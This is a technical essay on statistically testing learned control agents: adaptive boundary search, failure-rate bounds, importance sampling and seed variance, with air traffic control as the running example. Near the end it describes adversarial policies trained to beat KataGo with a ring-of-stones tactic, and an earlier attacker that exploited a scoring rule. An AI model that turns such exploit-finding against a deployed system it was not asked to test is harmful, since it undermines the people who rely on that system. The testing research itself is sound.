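Testers can get more information from each run by scoring how well it went. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022), Torben and colleagues write a vessel's requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how quantities behave over time. A requirement could be, for example, that the distance to every other ship stays above a minimum for the whole run. A program can then calculate the margin by which each simulation met the requirement, with a negative number for a violation.

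Torben and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to these margins and ran the next simulation where the predicted margin was low or the uncertainty high. Testing continued until the model covered the whole parameter space at the desired confidence, or until a simulation violated the requirement. They tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. A search that stops at the first violation can show that a declared domain is too wide, but to measure an envelope, testers would have to keep testing to find how far the violations extend.

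An agent can have a safe average margin and still fail too often. Suppose that two aircraft at the same level must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart, and that their closest distance averages 7 miles, with a standard deviation of 1 mile between runs. The average margin is 2 miles, but if the distances follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of runs still fall below the minimum, so the agent misses a 99% requirement. To meet it, the average distance would have to be at least about 7.3 miles. A surrogate that finds where the average margin reaches zero has found where the agent fails in half the runs.

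Some requirements are also hard to turn into a formula. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* argues that automated tests are insufficient for air traffic agents because the tests cannot capture the situational judgements of trained controllers. A boundary found by adaptive sampling therefore covers only the kinds of success that software can score.

### The problem of sharp edges

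A Gaussian process with a typical covariance function models performance as changing gradually, but a neural policy's performance may change abruptly. If the agent chooses between a left turn and a right turn, a tiny change in the aircraft's positions can switch its choice and change the outcome of the run. The sudden jump in one of the action-stacking agent's inputs could have the same effect.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 99.8% of runs at crossing angles below 90 degrees, and its success rate drops abruptly to 60% above that. If the testers have results only at 80 and 100 degrees, a smooth surrogate will show a gradual decline between them. If that decline is linear, the estimated success rate falls to 99% at 80.4 degrees, which puts the 99% boundary almost ten degrees too low. This error is on the safe side, and further tests would reduce it.

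The opposite error, underestimating uncertainty, is more dangerous. If performance changes slowly across most of the map, the fitted surrogate treats results at distant points as strongly correlated. It can then assign low uncertainty to a region after very few tests and stop sampling there, even if performance drops sharply somewhere in that region.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation*, developed a search for what they call performance boundaries, places where a small change in the scenario moves a vehicle from one kind of outcome to another. Mullins describes the experiments at length in his dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018). He argues that testers learn little from scenarios in which the vehicle will almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail. He also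 warns that testing only the worst conditions can miss boundaries elsewhere.

Mullins compared two ways of choosing the next tests. One fits a Gaussian process and favours points where the predicted surface is steep and the uncertainty is high. The other scores each candidate point without fitting a surface. It multiplies the variation in outcomes among the point's nearest tested neighbours by their average distance from the point, with an adjustable weight on each factor. The score is high where similar scenarios had different outcomes and where few tests are nearby.

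He tried both on artificial functions made of flat plateaus with sudden drops, whose true boundaries he knew. He also included a Sobol sequence, which spreads tests evenly without using earlier results, and LOLA-Voronoi, an established adaptive method designed to make a surrogate accurate everywhere. The table gives the results for a function of three conditions. Precision is the share of tests that landed near a boundary, and coverage is the share of the boundaries that had tests nearby.

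| Method | Precision after 3,000 tests | Coverage after 3,000 tests | Tests to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 3.5% | 1.3% | 26,200 |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 4.2% | 1.5% | Not reached |
| Gaussian process | 7.4% | 2.6% | 21,300 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.2% | 4.7% | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbour method needed less than half as many tests as the even spread. It was also faster, taking about 2 seconds for 3,000 tests compared with 33 seconds for the Gaussian process. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes fitting take about eight times as long. But even the best method had covered less than 5% of the boundaries after 3,000 tests, with only three conditions to explore.

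Irrelevant conditions make the search harder. When Mullins added conditions that had no effect on the outcome, the nearest-neighbour method lost about 90% of its precision and performed about as well as the even spread. He then added a step that estimates how much each condition matters and gives less weight to the unimportant ones when measuring distance. With this step, the method lost only about 15% of its precision.

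### A search with 18 conditions

Mullins used this improved version on the software of an autonomous underwater vehicle, which had to visit several areas, transmit data during a set time window, avoid obstacles and return home. He varied 18 conditions, including the positions of the obstacles and the start time, which determined the tidal current. Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it obeyed the safety rules. He submitted a million simulations for the adaptive search and a million for a Sobol sequence, and obtained 883,000 and 850,000 valid runs respectively.

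The adaptive search was much better at finding rare boundaries. The share of samples on the most common boundary fell by 20%, while the share on each of the others rose by at least half. But the average distance from a sample to the nearest boundary was only about 10% shorter than with the even spread. Mullins had found a large advantage with three conditions, but with 18 it was modest. On Bluebird's twin, a million thirty-minute runs would take about 104 days one at a time, although testers could run many in parallel.

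The search also produced boundary pairs, which are neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes. In one pair, the main difference was the transmission window. With a longer window, the vehicle obeyed the safety rules but wasted fuel trying to get past a barrier and failed its mission. With a shorter window, it left for the transmission area earlier and had enough fuel to finish the mission, but then became trapped between obstacles and cut through a forbidden zone to get home. A tester who saw only the success rates would have struggled to work out why the window mattered.

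This experiment is evidence only about the search method, since the vehicle's software was hand-written and its developers had deliberately made some of its decisions poor. A learned air traffic agent would add another difficulty because the same scenario can end differently each time. Mullins tested the effect of such randomness with his artificial functions. The search still worked when outcomes were uncertain only near the boundary, though it became no better than an even spread of scenarios once the uncertain band was very wide. Random failures across the whole space harmed the search more. Its precision dropped steeply as the failure rate rose from zero to 10%, because it treated every isolated failure as a possible boundary, but it remained more precise than the even spread.

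The nearest-neighbour method is also poorly suited to a required success rate of 99%. It favours scenarios where outcomes vary most, which is where the agent succeeds half the time. In still air, the variance of the invented agent's outcomes is about thirty times higher with ten aircraft than with four, so the search would cluster around ten. High-variance scenarios suited Mullins, who wanted informative scenarios for engineers, but finding the 99% boundary requires a rule that includes the threshold, as the straddle rule does.

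### Boundary pairs for a neural driver

Boundary pairs also exist for learned systems. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) presents GenBo, a tool that searches for them in Dave-2, a neural network that steers a car along its lane. GenBo found pairs at different stages of the network's training, even for well-trained versions. This suggests that more training may move the edges of a policy's competence without removing them, so testers can't assume that a good agent has none.

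The GenBo study focuses mainly on recoverable pairs, in which an expert driver could have avoided the failure. The same distinction matters for an air traffic map. If two aircraft start six nautical miles apart at the same level and close head-on at 15 miles a minute, they will break the five-mile minimum in four seconds, before the next radar update, so no agent or controller could prevent it. If testers include such starting positions, part of the boundary will reflect the geometry of the scenario rather than the agent's competence.

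GenBo uses the recoverable cases as extra training data to try to help the network on new roads with similar difficulties. This is a good use of a boundary search during development, but the retrained network needs a new competence map.

### How well does a predicted failure region match the real one?

A neural network surrogate can also handle sharp edges, because it can represent more complicated boundaries than a smooth Gaussian process. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach in three simulated environments. In PredatorPrey, three agents have to catch a prey before time runs out. In CoopNavi, three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross pits, stumps and grass without falling.

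The researchers first trained the surrogate on failures of a different agent, either another version of the target agent or one that used another algorithm. Then they ran 150,000 tests on the target agent and updated the surrogate after every 5,000. They drew 20% of the tests at random from the normal range of situations. For each of the rest, they kept drawing situations until the surrogate gave one a failure score above 0.5. This method therefore concentrates tests on predicted failures rather than on the boundary around them, as level-set estimation does.

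Yang and colleagues checked the result on a separate set of 200,000 situations in which they knew whether the target agent had failed. Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the surrogate predicted.

| Environment | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey | 5.8% | 24.8% | 55.5% | 24.0% |
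| CoopNavi | 13.7% | 63.9% | 36.8% | 51.4% |
| BipedalWalker | 17.2% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 27.0% |

Precision improved everywhere, so the method finds failures more efficiently. But recall is at least as important for mapping an envelope, because a missed failure lies in an area marked safe, while a false alarm makes the envelope too small. In PredatorPrey, 76% of the real failures were outside the predicted failure region after 150,000 tests, up from 44.5% before testing began.

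Testers can raise recall by lowering the score at which they count a situation as a predicted failure. With a cutoff of 0.1 and 5% random tests, recall in PredatorPrey reached 94.4%, but precision was 3.5%, or about 27 false alarms for every real failure. An envelope that excluded every predicted failure might be too small to be useful.

Neither number directly measures how often the agent fails in the region that remains, which is what the testers want to know. If failures are rare overall, that region could meet a 99% requirement even with poor recall. The surrogate's score doesn't measure the failure rate either, because the researchers trained the surrogate on equal numbers of failures and successes. Failures are much less common in reality, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of failure. The testers would have to run fresh tests inside the proposed envelope to measure the rate.

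The three environments also differ from an air traffic map, so the comparison is rough. In PredatorPrey and CoopNavi, the surrogate received 60 numbers describing the first five frames of each run. That is far more inputs than the invented agent's four conditions, but they also included information about the agents' opening moves. BipedalWalker is a closer match because its ten inputs describe only the terrain, and the surrogate still missed 73% of the failures there.

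The random tests were essential. When Yang and colleagues left them out and tested only where the surrogate predicted failure, recall after 150,000 tests fell to 10% in PredatorPrey and 4.5% in BipedalWalker. Testing kept confirming failures that the surrogate could already predict and missed others. Testers therefore have good reason to use some of their tests on scenarios that their selection rule would not choose, whatever that rule is.

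For smaller budgets, the study offers a second mode that blends three existing surrogates and adjusts only their weights. After 10,000 tests, it outperformed the first mode in all three environments on average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall over all cutoffs. In CoopNavi, it scored 0.541, compared with 0.213 for the first mode. However, the method learned to rely mostly on a surrogate that the researchers had already trained on data from the agent under test, and testers won't have such a surrogate for a new policy.

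Testers may have a map of the agent's previous version, and the "before" columns indicate how useful it is. In PredatorPrey and CoopNavi, the initial surrogate came from another version of the same agents. It found 55.5% of the new version's failures in PredatorPrey and 36.8% in CoopNavi, and most of its warnings were false. After retraining an agent, testers could use the old map to decide where to test first, but they would be unwise to assume its boundary still holds.

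## How many test runs does a boundary need?

A boundary from a search or a fitted curve is only a proposal. Testers still have to show, with fresh runs, that the agent succeeds often enough on the safe side of it. The number of runs they need depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose the agent completes n independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any f that makes the chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

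f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 59 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5%. For larger numbers of runs, n, the bound is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1%.

A failure does not have to end the test if the testers have planned for it. The table shows how many runs it takes to rule out each failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
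|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The testers have to choose a column before they start. If they keep going until they see 59 successes in a row, an agent that fails 5% of the time will produce that streak after about 390 runs on average.

These numbers limit the risk of accepting a bad agent, but a good agent can still fail the test. With two aircraft, the invented agent succeeds in 99.8% of runs, above the required 99%, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs and so failing the test. If the testers plan 628 runs and allow two failures, its chance of passing rises from 55% to 87%.

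With four aircraft in still air, the agent succeeds in 99.2% of runs, which also meets the requirement. But it has only a 9% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and the testers would need roughly 14,000 runs for an 80% chance of showing that it qualifies. Conditions close to the boundary need by far the most runs, so a measured envelope will usually be smaller than the true one.

### A map of 100 cells

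Suppose the testers divide their map into 100 cells, ten levels of traffic by ten bands of wind, and want to show that the failure rate is below 5% in each. At 59 clean runs per cell, they need 5,900 runs. At nine seconds per run, that takes about 15 hours on Bluebird's twin.

This is enough if each claim is used on its own, but a controller who relies on the whole map needs all 100 claims to be true. If the agent failed 5% of the time in every cell, about five of the 100 cells would pass by luck, and the chance of at least one passing would be over 99%.

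The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of claims. Each of the 100 cells is allowed a 0.05/100 = 0.0005 chance of error. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% even if the results in different cells are related. Each cell now needs 149 clean runs (ln 0.0005 / ln 0.95 = 148.2, rounded up), and the whole map needs 14,900.

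The correction makes each claim 100 times stricter but requires only two and a half times as many runs. Lowering the acceptable failure rate increases the number of runs more. To show a rate below 1%, the testers would need 29,900 runs if they judged each cell alone and 75,700 if all the claims had to hold together. A surrogate model could reduce these totals if its assumptions hold.

### What three examination runs can establish

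The Machine Basic Training examination consists of three thirty-minute exercises. Three runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. An agent that fails one run in three would pass all three exercises about 30% of the time. Even the 63% bound is optimistic, because the formula assumes the exercises are random draws from the traffic the agent will face, but instructors designed them for teaching and assessment.

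Adding more examination runs would not solve the problem, because an instructor watches each exercise, and watching the 5,900 runs for the map would take 2,950 hours.

The examination is much better at finding faults in how an agent works. When Carvell and colleagues had the rules-based agent Hawk assessed, it never lost separation, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure that aircraft would stay apart. A program that counted only losses of separation would have recorded three successes. An expert can recognise a poor technique even when it does no harm, and one clear example proves that the agent uses it. Developers can also learn what to fix from the reports, which they can't do from a success rate.

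### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the testers judge every outcome correctly. If their scoring program misses one failure in five, 299 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.25%.

The testers also have to draw every run in a cell from the same distribution, and the bound applies to the average failure rate over that distribution. If they spread crossing angles evenly but most real aircraft in the sector cross at shallow angles, the real failure rate could be higher than the bound. They also cannot simply count the successes from an adaptive search, because it selects scenarios based on earlier results.

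Finally, the runs must be independent, which is easy to get wrong in a simulator. If nothing in a scenario varies and the policy always takes its most probable action, running it 59 times gives the same result each time and counts as only one test. Even training can repeat exactly. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs on a hover task started from the same random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, and produced policies with identical parameters.

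To get independent runs, testers have to draw new starting positions, winds and pilot delays each time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that calculations on graphics processors can differ even with a fixed seed, but testers should not rely on these tiny rounding differences as a substitute for different traffic.

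Similar scenarios cause a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose the testers take 23 recordings of real traffic and make 13 variants of each by changing the wind slightly. They have 299 runs, but an agent that copes with one variant will probably cope with the other twelve. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a standard formula for the effect of such overlap in training data, and it applies equally to test runs. If N results have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

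(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

times the variance of a single result. With N = 13 and ρ = 0.5, the variants of one recording are worth about 1.9 independent runs. The whole set is then worth about 43, which supports a failure rate below roughly 7% instead of 1%. If every run succeeds, the results contain no information about ρ, so a cautious tester would count each recording as one run. Twenty-three clean runs give a bound of 12%.

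Testers can check for hidden dependence by testing the same policy in several blocks. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) does this for robot-arm policies that learned by imitating people. It compares how much one policy's results vary between repeated tests with how much they would vary if the draws were independent. More variation than that would suggest that something other than chance changed between the blocks. Of the four training methods in the study, Diffusion Policy gave the least repeatable results, both between repeated tests and between policies trained from different seeds.

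### When failures are too rare to wait for

To show that an agent fails no more than once in 100,000 runs, testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then correcting the results for the change.

Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ in normal operation and q(τ) its probability under the testers' altered distribution. Each run gets a weight w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ), and the estimated failure rate over N runs is

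f̂ = (1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) · 1{run i fails},

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. On average, this estimate is exactly right, provided that q gives some chance to every failure that could occur in normal operation.

For example, suppose a sudden wind shift occurs in 1% of normal runs. The agent fails in 10% of those and never otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the testers would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If they instead include a wind shift in half of the runs, they will see about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. Its standard error is about one seventh of that from ordinary testing, which would need about 50 times as many runs to match it.

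The runs without a wind shift have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If one of them failed, the estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. Weights can become far larger when the altered distribution rarely samples conditions that are common in reality. He and colleagues limit the weights in their imitation-learning experiments by drawing a fixed share of cases from the normal distribution, so that with a share of 20%, no weight can exceed five.

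Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a version of importance sampling on four simulated systems in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. At every time step, a neural network uses the current state of the simulation to propose disturbances that are likely to lead to a failure. One of the systems advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the disturbances change the other aircraft's vertical speed. In ten million ordinary simulations of this system, the collision rate was 2.23 in 100,000.

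The researchers then gave each method 50,000 runs, enough for about one collision in ordinary testing, and repeated the experiment ten times. The estimates from ordinary testing were off by 54% of the true rate on average, compared with 18% for the new method. On a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground, the new method reduced the average error from 74% to 9%.

An older importance sampling method did badly on a simpler problem, an upside-down pendulum that can fall left or right. It learned to produce falls in only one direction, so its estimates were about half the true failure rate. The estimates also varied little between trials, so a tester who saw ten of them would have had no reason to suspect that half the failures were missing.

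*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) applies the same idea to reinforcement-learning agents in simulated driving and humanoid control. It finds likely failures by studying related but weaker agents, which fail more often. The method estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. For an air traffic agent, earlier versions of the policy from the same training run could be the weaker agents.

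Importance sampling also has no bound as simple as the one for clean runs. As *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out, the estimate is right on average, but it is hard to say how far to trust it after a limited number of simulations. The testers must also know p. If wind shifts actually occur in 2% of runs, the estimate in the example will be half what it should be, and running more simulations will not correct it.

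### A map belongs to one policy

All these runs test a single frozen policy. If the developers retrain with the same code and settings but a different seed, they get another policy that may behave quite differently. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a training method to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to an individual animal. By this analogy, developers can learn a lot about one agent from thousands of tests but little about others trained the same way.

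Some of the siblings can be very bad. Patterson and colleagues used DQN, a reinforcement-learning method, to train many agents on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld, and about 5% performed very poorly. A researcher who trained ten agents would have had a 60% chance of seeing only good ones. The formula for clean runs applies here too, with trained agents in place of test runs, so it would take 59 good agents in a row to show that fewer than 5% are bad. On another task, which had a cliff, a few DQN agents learned to jump off it immediately in every run.

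In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents with each of two common methods, PPO and SAC, on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They also tested two newer methods, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, on 48 of the tasks. On a task that requires swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. On a task that requires a two-legged figure to stand, PPO scores ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

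The table shows the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles late in training, as a share of the possible range of scores. The gap is averaged over the 21 tasks on which every method had some success.

| Training method | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|
| PPO | 33.4% |
| SAC | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | 17.5% |
| TD-MPC | 10.5% |

For comparison, the largest spread in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, was 5%.

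A few extra seeds may not reveal the variation. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, three training runs on each of two tasks happened to agree closely, but the next 17 gave different results. Agarwal and colleagues found that stable median scores on 26 Atari games required 50 to 100 runs, although researchers commonly use three to ten.

The variation can be small. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data, and reports average variances in success rate between 0.001 and 0.006 across seeds, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Some of this variation may come from the limited number of test runs per agent. It is small enough for comparing training methods, which was the study's purpose, but a drop of three points, from 99% to 96%, would take a cell out of the invented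 agent's envelope.

None of these studies measured how far an agent's boundary moves from one seed to the next. They compared average scores or success rates, but two agents with the same average could fail in different cells.

Continuing to train an existing policy can also change its behaviour a great deal, even when the update is small. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) finds very large swings in reward from one training step to the next in policies that learn by imitation, even while the error that training minimises barely changes. Good and bad policies can have almost the same parameters. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) offers a theoretical explanation for this sensitivity in reinforcement learning. In some environments, the effect of a slight change in an early action grows exponentially over the run, so performance does not vary smoothly with the policy's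 parameters.

Repairing a weak cell by training the agent on more scenarios like it may also reduce performance elsewhere. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classification task, in which they compared two networks. The first trained on ten kinds of unusual case, with little variety among the ordinary ones. The second trained on more varied ordinary cases but had not seen nine of the unusual kinds. The first network was more accurate on those nine kinds (77.2% versus 45.4%) but less accurate on ordinary cases (70.8% versus 92.4%).

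Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, developed a tool that lets a trained agent continue learning in a range of changed environments. It produces one map of where the agent adapts successfully and another of where it loses abilities it had before. The maps help developers decide whether an agent can safely keep learning after release.

After retraining, then, the count of clean runs goes back to zero, whether it stood at 5,900 or 14,900.

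Developers who train several policies and keep the best one also face the multiple-comparisons problem. If they train twenty policies that each fail in exactly 1% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete 299 runs without a failure by luck. To avoid this, they can use one set of runs to choose the policy and a new set of 299 to test it.

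## Can an agent fail inside the region where it usually succeeds?

If a new policy completes its 299 runs in one cell of the map without a failure, the testers can count the cell as part of the envelope at a required success rate of 99%. But that rate is an average over everything the cell doesn't specify, such as the aircraft's exact starting positions, and two policies can reach the same average in very different ways.

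One policy might fail in 0.5% of runs from any starting position because a pilot occasionally responds late. Another might always fail from a small pocket of starting positions that makes up 0.5% of the cell, and never fail elsewhere. Both succeed in 99.5% of runs, but they could perform very differently in a trial. If an airline's timetable puts the same three flights in that pocket every morning, the second policy will fail every morning.

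A sweep can easily miss such a pocket. Suppose the testers vary four conditions and the pocket spans a tenth of the range of each. It then fills 0.1⁴, or one ten-thousandth, of the whole space, so 299 runs at random settings have a 3% chance of hitting it at least once. A grid with five levels per condition has 625 settings, but its levels are a quarter of the range apart, so each condition has only a one-in-three chance of having a level inside the pocket. The whole grid therefore has a 1 in 81 chance (about 1%) of hitting the pocket, compared with about 6% for 625 random settings.

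To find pockets like this, testers need some clue about where to look.

### Clues from dangerous positions and past failures

One clue is where another program got into trouble. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to test agents that had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros:

1. A search program tries actions until Mario loses a life, then backs up and tries something else, until it finds a sequence of actions that completes the level.
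2. The testers mark the states on this successful path where the search had to back up, because another action there led to a lost life.
3. They replay the path as far as a marked state and hand control to the agent.
4. The agent fails the test if Mario loses a life within the next 40 steps.

The successful path went through every starting position, so each test can be passed. The researchers ran each test ten times on agents with different sets of moves. After 80,000 training episodes, an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the basic tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. The tests start from dangerous positions, so these rates don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary play.

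The less safe agent had the fewest problems at the early positions, which it had practised most. When Tappler and colleagues also started tests a few steps before and after the marked states, they found failures at two positions where the basic tests had found none. The initial search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

For an air traffic agent, the search program would look for instructions that keep a group of aircraft apart. The testers would then give the agent control at moments when a wrong instruction had led to a loss of separation.

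An agent's training runs can also help locate its failures. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that trains a small neural network on the starting conditions and outcomes of those runs to predict failures. It leaves out the earliest runs, when the agent failed almost everywhere. Indago then changes new scenarios little by little to raise the predicted chance of failure. To choose each change, it can calculate which condition affects the prediction most, and in which direction. It simulates only the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure.

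Biagiola and Tonella tested an agent that parks a car, one that makes a humanoid robot walk and one that drives around a track. They had trained each agent until it succeeded in all of its last 100 training runs. Indago still found failures, about 50% more than the method from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which generates many random scenarios and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. When they grouped similar failures together, Indago's were also 78% more diverse on average.

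Most of these failures were not bad luck. Two of the simulators behave randomly, so the researchers ran each scenario there ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed more than half the runs.

Indago's predictor was surprisingly weak. On held-out training runs of the parking agent, only 24% of the failures it predicted were real, and it found only 17% of the real ones. The search still worked because the predictor only had to indicate which direction made failure more likely. But a predictor that misses this many failures would make a very poor map of the envelope.

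### Steering the search

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search among whole runs instead of starting conditions. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates it has found:

1. Run the agent from random starting positions and keep these runs as the first generation.
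2. Score each run by how little reward the agent collected, how likely a statistical model considers a failure, and how narrowly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the alternatives.
3. Create new runs from the high-scoring ones. STARLA can join the start of one run to the end of another at a point where the agent values its options almost identically. It can also alter one state slightly and let the agent continue from there.
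4. After up to ten generations, replay the best runs in the simulator and keep those that the agent follows and that end in failure.

The researchers tried STARLA on two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and fails if the cart leaves its track. In Mountain Car, an agent drives a weak car up a hill and fails if the car goes over the opposite edge. With the same number of simulated runs, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in Cart-Pole and 466 in Mountain Car, while random testing found 1,789 and 390.

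These are poor examples of agents that usually succeed, since random testing produced a failure in about a third of Cart-Pole runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that failures are common because the standard rewards do little to discourage them, and they expect far fewer in real applications.

Any guided search can also use all its tests on one weakness. To help prevent this, *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the space of conditions into boxes and counts the tests and failures in each. While recent tests keep producing failures, it makes small changes to scenarios whose outcomes are sensitive to such changes. When failures become less frequent, it moves to untested boxes, usually next to those with high failure rates but sometimes anywhere in the space.

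One of the five agents tested was ACAS Xu, a neural network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. DiCriTest found 973 failures in 100,000 tests, while random testing found about 360, judging from the published comparison. The table shows these results alongside STARLA's.

| Agent | Failures per 1,000 random tests | Extra failures from guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 329 | 32% |
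| Mountain Car | 132 | 19% |
| ACAS Xu | About 4 | 172% |

Guidance helped most with the agent that failed least often, which is encouraging for testers of good agents. But three agents and two search methods are too few to establish a pattern.

DiCriTest's lead over other guided methods is less certain. On average, it found 56% more failures than MDPFuzz, an earlier tool that repeatedly alters promising scenarios. Much of this average comes from a 183% gain on one driving agent, which was tested only 600 times. The gains on the other four agents were between 20% and 31%.

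The ACAS Xu result also depends on how many exploratory tests go to the neighbours of boxes with high failure rates. Chu and colleagues tried six settings and used the best one in the comparison. With four of the other five settings, DiCriTest found between 585 and 752 failures, fewer than the roughly 800 that their figures imply for MDPFuzz. A tester with a new agent wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

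### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The strongest known case of a hidden weakness comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

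Human amateurs can beat the attacker, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stays high until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

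Later defences worked against the original attack but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of KataGo whose developers had added ring positions to its training. A newly trained attacker won 91% of games against it. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and retraining KataGo to resist them, but another new attacker won 81% of games against the resulting version. These percentages are not directly comparable because KataGo looked ahead by different amounts in the two tests. A Go program that the researchers trained with a different type of neural network also lost most of its games to a new attacker.

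Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring. The developers knew about this specific weakness, could generate as many examples as they wanted and had a perfect simulator, but they couldn't remove it. An air traffic team that finds a pocket of failures should therefore not assume that retraining on a few examples will eliminate it.

### Are such failures too artificial to matter?

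Nobody in a London sector is trying to make the agent fail. An attacker can steer every game of Go towards a ring of stones, but air traffic might never produce the equivalent position. On this view, failures found by search depend on an opponent that the agent will never face.

An early version of the Go attack shows why this objection deserves attention. In 2022, the researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, under a scoring rule for computers that leaves hopeless stones on the board. KataGo would have won those games under the rules people normally use. After Go players objected, the researchers changed KataGo to block this tactic and retrained the attacker. Retraining produced the ring attack, which works under ordinary rules.

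Researchers can exclude artificial failures by restricting the search and running it again. Biagiola and Tonella did this with rules for valid scenarios. In the parking task, no other car may occupy the target space, and the agent's car must start far enough from parked cars to manoeuvre. In the driving task, the track can't cross itself or contain a turn sharper than 170 degrees. The same rules applied during training, so Indago found failures in the kinds of situation the agents had trained on.

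The failures STARLA finds are harder to trust because it joins pieces of different runs. If the agent departs from a joined run during replay, STARLA replaces the state the agent sees with the one from that run. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this on the grounds that at least 94% of the replacements were close to the original, with a cosine distance below 0.25. But the angle between two sets of measurements within that limit can be as large as 41 degrees, so some of the failures might never occur in an unbroken run.

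A scenario can also obey every rule and still be impossible to survive. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by running each test on many policies and keeping it only if at least one survives. Of the remaining tests, the method favours those that most policies fail. It also groups tests by how the policies behave and keeps the hardest in each group, so the suite doesn't fill up with copies of one problem.

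The researchers trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. For the table, they used MDPFuzz to find failures of one policy in each game, then tested 20 other strong policies on a selection of those failures.

| Game | Failures confirmed as survivable | Failure rate of other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% |
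| Breakout | 63% | 24% |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% |

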